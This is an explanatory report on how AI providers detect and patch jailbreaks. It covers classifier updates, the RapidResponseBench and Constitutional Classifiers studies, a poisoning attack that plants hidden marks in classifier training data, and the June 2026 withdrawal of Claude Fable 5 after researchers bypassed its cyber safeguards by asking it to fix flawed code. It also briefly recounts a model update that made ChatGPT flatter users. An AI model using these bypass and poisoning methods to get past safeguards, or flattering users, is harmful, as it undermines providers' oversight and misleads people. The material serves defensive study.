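# Updating deployed AI models after newly discovered jailbreaks: rollout, secrecy and versioning

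## What a provider can change after a model is released

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Most users don't have a copy of the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, keep the weights of their main models on servers they control, and people use the models through an app or through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests. A company that runs a model for others in this way is its provider, and it can keep changing the service long after release.

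Providers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network, and they put further defences around the model. Any such measure against misuse is a safeguard. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards and produces output the provider intended to block. Once someone finds one, the provider needs a patch, a term borrowed loosely from software. Here it means any change to the running system meant to stop the known jailbreak, whether or not the model itself changes.

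### Universal and narrow jailbreaks

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls a jailbreak universal if adding the same text to many different requests gets a model to give forbidden answers. His example is "Do Anything Now", a prompt from ChatGPT's early days that users could attach to almost any question. A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a few.

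*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, uses a stricter definition, calling a jailbreak "universal" only if it reliably draws out detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of questions in one domain. The definition was written with a particular threat in mind, someone without scientific training who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. That person has many questions, cannot check whether an answer is right, and gains little from textbook generalities. A narrow jailbreak may give them a single step, while a universal one in effect gives them a model with no safeguards.

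Providers can't simply close every gap that jailbreaks exploit, because nobody can write a complete rule that separates dangerous requests from harmless ones. Instead, developers gather or generate examples of both, and training fits a boundary between them. The examples are finite, while the possible texts are practically unlimited, so some dangerous text will fall on the harmless side, and attackers look for it. Better data sharpens the boundary, as CNAS puts it, but no model generalises perfectly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls full robustness "probably impossible" and adds that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by correcting the faulty line of code, but a trained boundary has no such line, and retraining can shift it in places that nobody meant to change.

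Defences can still help. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic preferred to ask how much effort a jailbreak takes, since enough effort deters many people. That effort varies widely. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes about 1,700 hours of attacks by outside testers on one Anthropic system. Nobody found a technique that got answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. (Experts outside that programme had broken a slightly earlier version, with much work and automated tools.) Three months later, according to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

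### Attack success and false positives

Safety classifiers do much of the blocking. These are separate, usually smaller models that score each request or answer for danger. The provider picks a threshold, and the system blocks whatever scores above it. A lower threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless questions, so a patch has to be measured on both.

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that obtain the blocked output. Evaluators must decide what counts as obtaining it. Cunningham and colleagues used language models to list the details a full answer would contain, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as well against that list as an unguarded model's answer. The rate also applies only to the attacks tested, so a classifier that stops 99% of last year's jailbreaks may do much worse against new ones.

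The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that a safeguard blocks. On live traffic nobody knows for certain which requests were harmless, so providers tend to publish the share of all requests that the classifier blocked. Sharma and colleagues measured a rise of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on Claude's live traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues report a total refusal rate of 0.05% for the newer system. These figures are averages over all users, and a safeguard can block harmless requests from some of them, such as biologists, far more often. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives one classifier's false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions as 17.9% before a retraining and 21.5% after it.

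Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer harmful ones. It calls this band of requests the safety margin, which it can widen or narrow. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests in the safety margin gets past the classifier but yields little that the provider was worried about.

### Where a change can go

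Anthropic has described its plan as four layers, each meant to catch what the previous one missed: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and a procedure for handling jailbreaks that still turn up. Counting the system prompt and the model's training as well, the provider can intervene at several points.

A provider can first restrict who uses the model by closing accounts, demanding proof of identity, or keeping some capabilities for customers it has vetted. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company has offered two tiers of its Daybreak programme to approved security professionals since August 2026, and its models for exploit testing need separate approval. Anthropic manually vets the organisations it exempts from its classifiers. A provider can cut off access very quickly, but only by criteria it can already check. When a US government order in June 2026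 barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and suspended the model for everybody. Such measures burden legitimate customers and do not stop a thief who has a trusted customer's API key.

A provider can also change the system prompt, the instructions it places ahead of the user's text. This takes hours at most, since it only requires editing prose. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. The problem was clear by a Sunday in April 2025, and OpenAI added new system prompt text late that night, which removed much of the trouble. This method probably works less well against jailbreaks, because they succeed by getting the model to disregard its instructions. A poorly worded instruction can also alter the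 tone or content of every conversation in the product.

A provider can quickly make substantial changes to the input classifier, which scores the user's text before the model answers. Anthropic says that creating a new classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it takes one to two hours, with a further delay, sometimes of days, before it runs in production. The company trains these classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A more careful revision starts with that list and takes longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an update for which staff spent "several weeks" rewriting the rules, collecting comments from experts, retraining the classifier and checking the result. That update made the classifier more permissive, and in the company's tests it cut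 biology-related blocks by about 85%. A hurried change that makes a classifier stricter is likely to block ordinary questions near the forbidden subject. To limit this problem, Anthropic sends blocked Fable 5 requests to a less capable model, so the user still gets some kind of answer.

The most fundamental change a provider can make is to retrain the model, which alters its weights. This is an unattractive way to fix one jailbreak urgently, because it is slow and can disrupt almost any of the model's behavior. The provider trains the model further on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. The update that made GPT-4o too flattering combined several changes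 that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. Even updates without such problems can affect customers, and OpenAI warned them in its older developer documentation that the same prompt could work differently from one version to the next.

An output classifier scores an answer as the model generates it and cuts it off if the score crosses a threshold. It can stop a dangerous answer regardless of the jailbreak used, provided the answer looks dangerous. Attackers responded by having the model disguise its answers, sometimes so that they made sense only alongside the prompt. Retraining the classifier on more examples does not fully solve this, because it scores the answer without the prompt. Anthropic therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the two together. Cunningham and colleagues report that testers found 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the old arrangement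 and 2 in 226,000 against the new one, which used about 50% more compute. The new rate is about half the old one, but the counts are small, since the old rate would have produced only about four jailbreaks in 226,000 queries. A later version needs far less compute. It screens all traffic with a very lightweight detector that uses the model's internal activity, and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Anthropic allows weeks to months for redesigns of this kind.

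Offline monitoring examines records of finished conversations, within the limits of privacy rules and data retention periods. These monitors can be larger and slower than the real-time classifiers because no user is waiting, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says they perform better as a result. They cannot take back an answer, but the provider can use them to learn that a jailbreak is in use, how often, and from which accounts, and to find harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. Changing the monitors does not affect the answers users receive, so it can do little immediate harm unless the provider starts closing accounts based on a bad detector's results.

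### One update from start to finish

Anthropic pays outside researchers who report jailbreaks in models it is running. In 2025, its bounty for universal jailbreaks in the weapons domain ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. It also hires firms to watch public forums and black markets for unreported jailbreak techniques.

Staff first have to reproduce the attack to confirm that it works and find which part of the system failed. During testing organised by Sharma and colleagues, one participant seemed to have a universal jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the harmful text correctly, but a programming error, which retraining could not have fixed, let up to 128 further tokens (words or pieces of words) through after the flag.

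The provider then judges how severe the jailbreak is. Anthropic says it considers whether the technique is public, how universal it is, how much of the model's ability survives it, the cost of each possible fix, and how the fix would affect legitimate users. The model's remaining ability matters because many jailbreaks make it less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tested two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 with hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one and 49% under the other.

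If the fault lies in a classifier, the provider usually starts by having a language model write many variations on the reported attack, then trains the classifier on them. The provider then needs to test the classifier on variants that were not in the training data, since a patch that stops only the reported wording gives very little protection. Anthropic checked the method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier testing, split by date. Training on variations of the earlier half cut the attack success rate on the later half from 11% to 0.53%. The result is encouraging, but both halves came from the same testing programme, and Anthropic acknowledges that the method helps less against attacks unlike the ones it trained on.

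The provider also has to test the new classifier on ordinary traffic. One way is to set its threshold so that it blocks a small fixed share, say 0.1%, of a public collection of real conversations. A better way is a shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores live requests but its verdicts don't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues ran one for a month, starting on 1 December 2025. A provider can hardly wait that long when a dangerous jailbreak is already circulating, so it probably knows much less about the false positives of an urgent patch than those of a planned one.

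The provider then releases the patch and monitors both for people who get around it and for complaints from those it blocks by mistake. Anthropic says the whole process "often" takes one to ten days for a classifier fix. Training takes well under an hour of that, so faster training would barely shorten the process. Anthropic also predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It made this prediction in a document arguing that the safeguards were good enough for release.

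### Snapshots, aliases and rollback

A provider usually runs several versions of a model at once. A snapshot is a fixed version, traditionally with a date in its name, that customers can keep calling. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot. In OpenAI's changelog, for example, "gpt-5.6" points to GPT-5.6 Sol, and "chat-latest" moved to a newer model in June 2026 and again in August. According to Anthropic's *Models overview* in 2025, aliases typically moved within a week of a new release. A name without a date can now be either an alias or a snapshot, because Claude models from the 4.6 generation on use undated names for fixed snapshots, according to Anthropic's platform documentation.

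Both companies advise businesses to build on a fixed version. A business that has tuned its prompts to one snapshot doesn't want the model to change overnight. But when a provider patches a jailbreak in the weights, the patch arrives as a new snapshot and protects only the traffic that moves to it. The old snapshot stays available until the provider retires it, which can take months. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists one case in which developers who used older image models got six months' notice, from June to December 2026.

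Anthropic can put a new safety classifier in front of an old snapshot without asking customers to switch models. It promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, but the promise excludes the systems around the model, which it says include the safety classifiers. Customers therefore get the new protection, along with any new false positives, under the same model name.

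Providers limit the damage from a bad change with a staged rollout, releasing it to a small group first and widening access as results come in. If the change still goes wrong, they can roll users back to the previous version. OpenAI did both with an update that made its model flatter users. Before launch, the company tested the update on a small share of users, who liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the user data, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Staff watched the results over the weekend, changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began the rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

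A jailbreak patch is harder to roll back than a change of personality, such as the update that made ChatGPT more flattering, because the previous version of the classifier is vulnerable to the jailbreak. A provider that withdraws a patch because it blocks too many harmless requests makes the jailbreak possible again unless it has another fix ready.

### Weights that users have downloaded

Every change described so far requires the provider to control the computers that run the model. That control can extend to other companies' data centres. For example, Anthropic applies the same real-time classifiers when its models run on a partner's cloud service, though monitoring and rapid response there differ in some technical details.

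A provider can't change a copy of the weights on somebody else's machine. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and a thief could take weights that a developer meant to keep private. The provider's account checks, classifiers and monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover the copy, and whoever runs it decides which safeguards to add. Refusal training is part of the weights, so the copy keeps it, but someone with the file and some skill can train it away. One threat Anthropic plans for is an attacker who steals the weights, makes a version without safeguards and passes it on to others.

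A developer who learns of a jailbreak in a published model can release a corrected version and urge people to use it, but anyone who wants to use the jailbreak can keep running the old version.

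## RapidResponseBench: blocking a class of attacks from a few examples

A provider that runs its own model can often patch a reported jailbreak within days, but the attacker can then reword the prompt. To be worthwhile, a patch has to stop related attacks that nobody has reported yet.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a provider could build such patches from a handful of examples. Peng and colleagues were pessimistic about building a defence that resists every attack from the start. Attackers had publicly broken even strong new defences within hours of release. In computer vision, a decade of work and thousands of papers on a similar problem had brought only "limited progress", in the words of the security researcher Nicholas Carlini. Peng and colleagues therefore proposed that providers watch for jailbreaks that get through and quickly block the whole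 class of attacks each one belongs to. They called this rapid response and built RapidResponseBench to measure how well it works.

### The simulated provider

The benchmark simulates a provider that runs a language model behind an input classifier. The model is GPT-4o or one of two much smaller models with published weights, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The classifier is always Llama Guard 2, itself a language model. The simulated provider can discover that an answer was harmful after sending it, but can't check the answer while the model is writing it. Real providers are in this position whenever a proper check is expensive or slow, or needs a person.

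The attacks came from six families that other researchers had already published. In one, a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target model complies. The others hide the request inside an unrelated task, persuade the model to attach a warning instead of refusing, fill the prompt with examples of a model complying, lead up to the request over several turns, or encode it. For each family, the researchers also prepared a variant, such as one that uses a different kind of unrelated task or a different encoding.

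RapidResponseBench ran the attacks on harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list. The defences could learn from attacks on one set of 100 requests. A second set of 100 tested them against the original form of each attack, and a third tested them against the variant. No request appeared in more than one set, so a defence couldn't do well simply by memorising forbidden subjects.

The researchers then gave each defence a few successful attacks from every family, with one in the hardest condition and up to 25 in easier ones. Another language model judged whether the attacks that got through had produced harmful answers. To check the effect on ordinary users, the researchers measured how often the system refused prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

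### Proliferation and the five defences

One example is very little to train a classifier on, so all five defences start with what Peng and colleagues call proliferation, in which a language model generates many attacks similar to the one observed. The researchers asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to summarise the observed attack's strategy and then write a new attack that used it for a different harmful purpose. They made 1,000 attempts per family.

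Proliferation probably helps because a single attack mixes the features that make it work with accidental ones, such as its subject and phrasing. A thousand versions share the strategy but differ in those accidental features, so a classifier is more likely to learn the strategy. But the copies varied in quality. One was supposed to ask for a bomb, but the model wrote a request for a device to warn the neighbourhood in an emergency. Training on a prompt like that with the label "attack" teaches the classifier to block something harmless.

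The defences use the generated attacks in different ways:

- Guard fine-tuning retrains the input classifier on the observed attacks, the generated ones and an equal number of harmless prompts. The training set held roughly 10,000 to 12,000 prompts, and the classifier went through it once.
- Regex has a language model write text-matching rules, one for each known attack. The researchers tested every rule against the attack it should catch and a fixed set of harmless prompts, and allowed up to five tries. The system blocks any prompt that matches any rule.
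- Embedding turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A simple statistical model, logistic regression, multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability that the prompt is an attack.
- Guard few-shot leaves the classifier's weights alone. For every incoming prompt it finds the five most similar known attacks and shows them to the classifier as examples.
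- Defense prompt doesn't block anything. A language model writes a short reminder that makes the target refuse a known attack while still answering a harmless prompt, and the system attaches that reminder to similar prompts later.

### How well the patches worked

Guard fine-tuning did best. Given one example from each attack family, it cut the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the original attacks and 93.6% on the variants.

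Regex came closest to guard fine-tuning on the original attacks. With one example per family, both reduced the success rate more than 15-fold. But regex and the embedding method lost much more of their effect on the variants. For regex, this would be expected because its rules match particular strings of text. Guard few-shot lost less of its effect on the variants, and the defense prompt sometimes did better on them than on the originals. Most methods improved with more examples.

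Guard fine-tuning improved greatly with more proliferation. When the researchers skipped proliferation and repeated the single observed attack, the attack success rate averaged 12% across the original attacks and variants combined. With 1,000 proliferation attempts per family, it fell to about 1.3%. They kept the training set the same size, so the gain came from variety rather than quantity. Proliferation also roughly halved attack success rates against the regex and embedding defenses. Without proliferation, the defense prompt beat both regex and guard fine-tuning, but it barely improved as proliferation increased.

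Using a better model to generate attacks helped less than generating more of them. The researchers tested models from 8 billion to 405 billion weights. With guard fine-tuning, the attack success rate was about 40% lower using the strongest model than using the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. The other defences gained very little. A provider in a hurry should probably generate more attacks with the model it has before looking for a better one.

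Even at a 1.3% success rate, a persistent attacker may get through, so a patched classifier still needs the slower safeguards behind it. If every attempt had that chance of success and the attempts were independent, 50 attempts would succeed at least once about half the time (1 − 0.987^50 ≈ 0.48). Real attempts are not independent, and a provider that monitors accounts may close the attacker's account long before the fiftieth blocked prompt.

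### The cost in harmless requests

All five defences made the system refuse more of the WildChat prompts, though Peng and colleagues consider the increases acceptable. Guard fine-tuning caused only a minimal increase. After fine-tuning the guard, they adjusted its threshold so that the system refused as many prompts in the training set as it had before.

A real provider might block more harmless prompts than this result suggests, for two reasons. The harmless prompts in the training data came from WildChat, as did those in the test, and the researchers acknowledge that this partly explains the good result. They also used a version of WildChat that had already been filtered for inappropriate content, so it probably contains few prompts that are hard for a safety classifier to judge, such as a toxicologist's questions about poisons.

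Small increases in the false positive rate matter because providers handle so many requests. Suppose a service receives 10 million harmless requests a day and a patch raises its false positive rate by 0.1 percentage points. The patch then blocks 10,000 more harmless requests a day. If it also stops 450 jailbreak attempts a day, it blocks about 22 harmless requests for each attack it stops. That ratio may be acceptable if the attack yields help with a biological weapon, but very bad if it yields swear words. Ten such patches would block 100,000 harmless requests a day if each blocked different requests.

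An increase of this size is easy to miss in testing. When Sharma and colleagues tested their improved classifiers on 5,000 conversations from Claude's live traffic, the rise of 0.38 percentage points was only 19 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. A rise of 0.1 points would have been five. To measure such a small rise reliably, a provider needs a far larger sample and a way to decide which of the newly blocked requests were harmless.

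### What the experiment takes for granted

RapidResponseBench gives each defence a set of successful attacks, but a real provider has to find them first. Peng and colleagues suggest bounties and monitoring, which they expect to work best if most people who discover jailbreaks mean well and use techniques similar to those of malicious users. If an attacker finds an unusual technique and keeps it secret, the provider may never get a first example. Anthropic's offline monitors may catch such attacks, but an answer disguised well enough to get past the real-time classifier might get past them too.

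The benchmark also measures the speed of a response in examples rather than hours, but a real jailbreak keeps working while the provider confirms it, trains a new classifier and tests it. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer can cause serious harm. They think it suits cases where each failure does little damage, or where an attacker has to work with the jailbroken model for a long time.

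Making a weapon involves many steps, but it may not be one of those cases if the attacker has a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues describe a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets only partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps of a ten-step process is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They stress that this is an illustration, not an estimate. A universal jailbreak undermines the independence assumption, because a technique that works on the first step will probably work on the rest. Someone with such a jailbreak and a prepared list of questions could perhaps ask them all in an afternoon, and a patch that arrived three days later would not help. Rapid response does more against people who pick up the technique afterwards or don't yet know what to ask.

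The benchmark's variants are probably easier to stop than those a provider would face. The researchers fixed them in advance, so none was a response to the patched classifier. A real attacker can see which prompts the new classifier blocks and search for ones it misses. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute did something similar when they tested Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic reports that their work included an automated system that repeatedly refined attacks. The testers started with a weak jailbreak and ended with an effective universal one. The 93.6% reduction therefore best describes the effect on attackers who change their technique without studying the defence. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who learn how a rapid response system works may design attacks to evade it.

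### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic also kept working on defences that are already strong when an attack arrives. Two months after *Rapid Response*, a team that included Peng published the first Constitutional Classifiers. These multiply examples in a similar way, but start from a written constitution instead of observed attacks. Anthropic can translate and rephrase the generated examples, and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks, before anyone has found a way past the classifiers.

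To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to a bounty programme run with HackerOne. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Each could earn up to $15,000 for getting the prototype to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. Several of the best results exploited the grading instead of beating the classifiers, for example with very long answers that gained points through their length.

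The prototype achieved a strong result, but it refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product. The team then trained an improved version on smaller models, with a longer list of permitted content and different thresholds. The new version cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4% on a set of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. It increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%, and it blocked harmless chemistry questions noticeably more often than other harmless questions.

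In February 2025 Anthropic put a model guarded by these classifiers online and invited the public to break it. Over seven days, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with it, about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal, and another used one that was borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

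Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged so that participants could search for weaknesses in a fixed target. It says that in a live service it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered the classifiers and updated the system if it found a vulnerability. The demonstration didn't test this, but it seems reasonable, and the five quiet days would have given Anthropic time to study the failed attempts. The demonstration also made the attackers' work easier by giving them an automatic grader, which a real attacker wouldn't have, to check whether each answer was detailed enough.

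### The 2026 successor

Attackers got past the first system by having the model disguise its answers and by scattering a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text. Anthropic then moved to the exchange classifier. It later reduced the computation needed by screening traffic first with a smaller classifier and, in the newest system, with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with human attackers. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

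| System | Computing cost (first system = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Share of live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the reduction in extra computing. Anthropic says the newest system adds roughly 1% to the computing needed to run the model, against 23.7% for the original. The company also says that refusals fell by 87%, which is correct relative to the 0.38% rate in the 2025 paper. However, the older design in the table, which Anthropic had rebuilt with different thresholds, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that fall came before the probe. The newest system refuses slightly more than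 the two designs before it.

The evidence on robustness is weaker. Attackers found one serious jailbreak in the newest system, after 30 hours, and no universal one. If that system were only as strong as the oldest in the table, 198,000 queries would produce between three and four serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. So luck could explain the difference, though probably not all of it. The comparison with the two-stage design is almost uninformative, because that design's rate would produce fewer than two on average. Some of the tests also used different questions and rewards, and the classifiers guarded different Claude models.

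Under the new design, Anthropic can patch the defense by retraining either the probe or the larger classifier, because the final score for a suspicious conversation is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The larger classifier is a separate model that could protect several versions of Claude. The probe reads the internal activity of one model, so a provider with several snapshots in service would presumably have to train and test a probe for each.

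### Classifiers that keep learning

Many downloadable classifiers don't change once they are in use. *DARWIN* (2026) criticizes six of them for this, including Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma. Since 2025, several groups have tried to build classifiers that update repeatedly.

A classifier trained on new attacks may get worse at the cases it used to handle. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a classifier that picks out prompts unlike anything in its training data and learns from them. It reached its best performance against new attacks after a median of two rounds of adjustment, compared with four for Llama Guard, although the hardest attacks took 38. After all the updates, its F1 score on familiar kinds of prompt was still 85%, against 80% for the best alternative. F1 combines the share of attacks that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The classifier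 forgot little, but with that score it still makes a lot of mistakes.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a system in commercial use, in which a small classifier with 1.7 billion parameters screens conversations. Other software monitors the same traffic for new types of jailbreak and for harmful subjects that the classifier doesn't recognize. Each confirmed case starts a round of retraining. The developers followed the system through six rounds, which addressed three jailbreak techniques and three harmful subjects it had missed. The current classifier also helps filter the training data for its successor. This focuses training on the cases that are hard for it to classify, but it could also pass on a blind spot to the next version.

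Other designs look for attacks outside the provider's own traffic. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published jailbreak collections and research papers on a schedule the user sets, such as weekly or monthly, and adds what it finds to its reference material. It can find an attack before anyone tries it on the service, but it will miss techniques that nobody publishes. A monthly search is also slow compared with the one to ten days Anthropic usually allows for a classifier fix.

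All these systems learn partly from text that attackers write, which gives attackers some influence over the next version. *Rapid Poison* (2026) demonstrates an attack on Peng and colleagues' method, which it says Anthropic's safeguards also use. The attacker plants instructions in a jailbreak that the provider later copies, and the proliferation step spreads them through the training data. In the paper's experiments, corrupting 1% of that data was enough to reverse nearly all the verdicts the attacker targeted. The attacker could make the retrained classifier block harmless requests on a chosen subject or let through jailbreaks that carried a hidden mark.

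In one test that targeted legal questions, the standard procedure produced a classifier that blocked 98% of the harmless ones. The figure fell to 0% when the researchers generated the copies with a model trained to ignore planted instructions, though they expect automated attacks to get around any such model eventually. A provider can catch sabotage that makes a classifier block harmless questions by testing each new classifier on harmless questions from many subjects before release. This test would not reveal a hidden mark that lets jailbreaks through, since harmless questions should pass anyway.

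## Claude Fable 5: a model withdrawn and returned with a new classifier

In June 2026, Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop one reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it offered to the public, while the model was offline for everybody. The US government had barred foreign nationals from using the model three days after its release, and it lifted the order after 18 days of negotiation and engineering.

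### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, which Anthropic says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use. When its classifiers blocked a request about cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic said in its launch post that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions. Fable 5 also gave degraded answers about building powerful AI models, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, published by DeepLearning.AI.

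In the month before launch, Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on these safeguards. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private groups helped to attack them for thousands of hours in total, and Anthropic said that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But CNAS, citing the model's own documentation, reports that the UK institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to long, multi-step tasks within days. Both statements can be true if that jailbreak was narrow, or if Anthropic blocked it before launch.

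Anthropic had told the government several times that the release was coming, and nobody objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 2 June President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for AI developers to give the government early access to their strongest models. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that testing under the order was not due to start until 31 July. Officials had nevertheless told Anthropic that they would treat Fable 5 as the order's first test case, according to several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

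On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

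Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, one of them told Axios. An Anthropic source said that on a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it had to cut off access for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick evidently expected this. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told him that the company could no longer keep the model available, Lutnick answered "That's the point", according to Wall Street Journal reporting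 quoted by thezvi.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the shutdown with a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The model replied at 9:57 p.m., but at 9:59 p.m. the script received an error message recommending Opus 4.8. Anthropic had therefore withdrawn the model from customers worldwide within five hours of the letter. According to Nolan, the US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use.

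### What Amazon's researchers did

The fullest public description of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software vulnerabilities. Anthropic showed her the report and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her.

Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* explains that the researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with flaws planted in it. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to review this code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to fix the code, and Fable 5 complied. The researchers turned its output into scripts that test whether the fixes work, which took several manual steps.

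Anthropic describes the results in slightly more alarming terms, saying that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, for one of them, produced code that demonstrated how to exploit it. The two descriptions are probably compatible, because a script that tests a fix usually has to trigger the original flaw, and code that triggers a flaw is a simple demonstration of an exploit.

Anthropic tested whether other models could find the same flaws. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-source Chinese model, could all identify them. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. On this evidence, attackers would have gained nothing from Fable 5 that they couldn't already get elsewhere.

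But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, which were known or planted. If the same technique also worked on harder code, Fable 5 might find flaws that GPT-5.5 would miss. thezvi doesn't think this worry applies, because an attacker would still have to work backwards from each repair to the flaw and then build the exploit. He proposes an experiment using real, unpatched code for which Mythos had built an exploit but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. Testers would try to reach the same result through Fable 5 with Amazon's technique. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but its announcement doesn't describe such a test.

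### The dispute over fixing or withdrawing

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the most detailed government account the day after the order, and Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises it. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and "reluctantly" imposed the controls when he declined. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people use a cyberweapon is almost certainly serious. Administration officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, which goes well beyond what Moussouris and Anthropic found in Amazon's report.

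Anthropic rejected most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, and that the letter contained no specific concern. Sources close to the company told Fox Business that it had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also objected in the statement to treating one narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall. It argued that every provider's safeguards have such jailbreaks, so this standard would stop nearly all new releases.

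Both sides agree that Anthropic kept Fable 5 running on Friday afternoon and argued that the finding was minor. They disagree about whether Anthropic also refused to fix the model. If the 90-minute deadline is accurate, the company could only have met it by switching the model off, because a fix would have taken too long. Training and testing a classifier takes Anthropic about 90 minutes at its fastest, and launching it can take days more.

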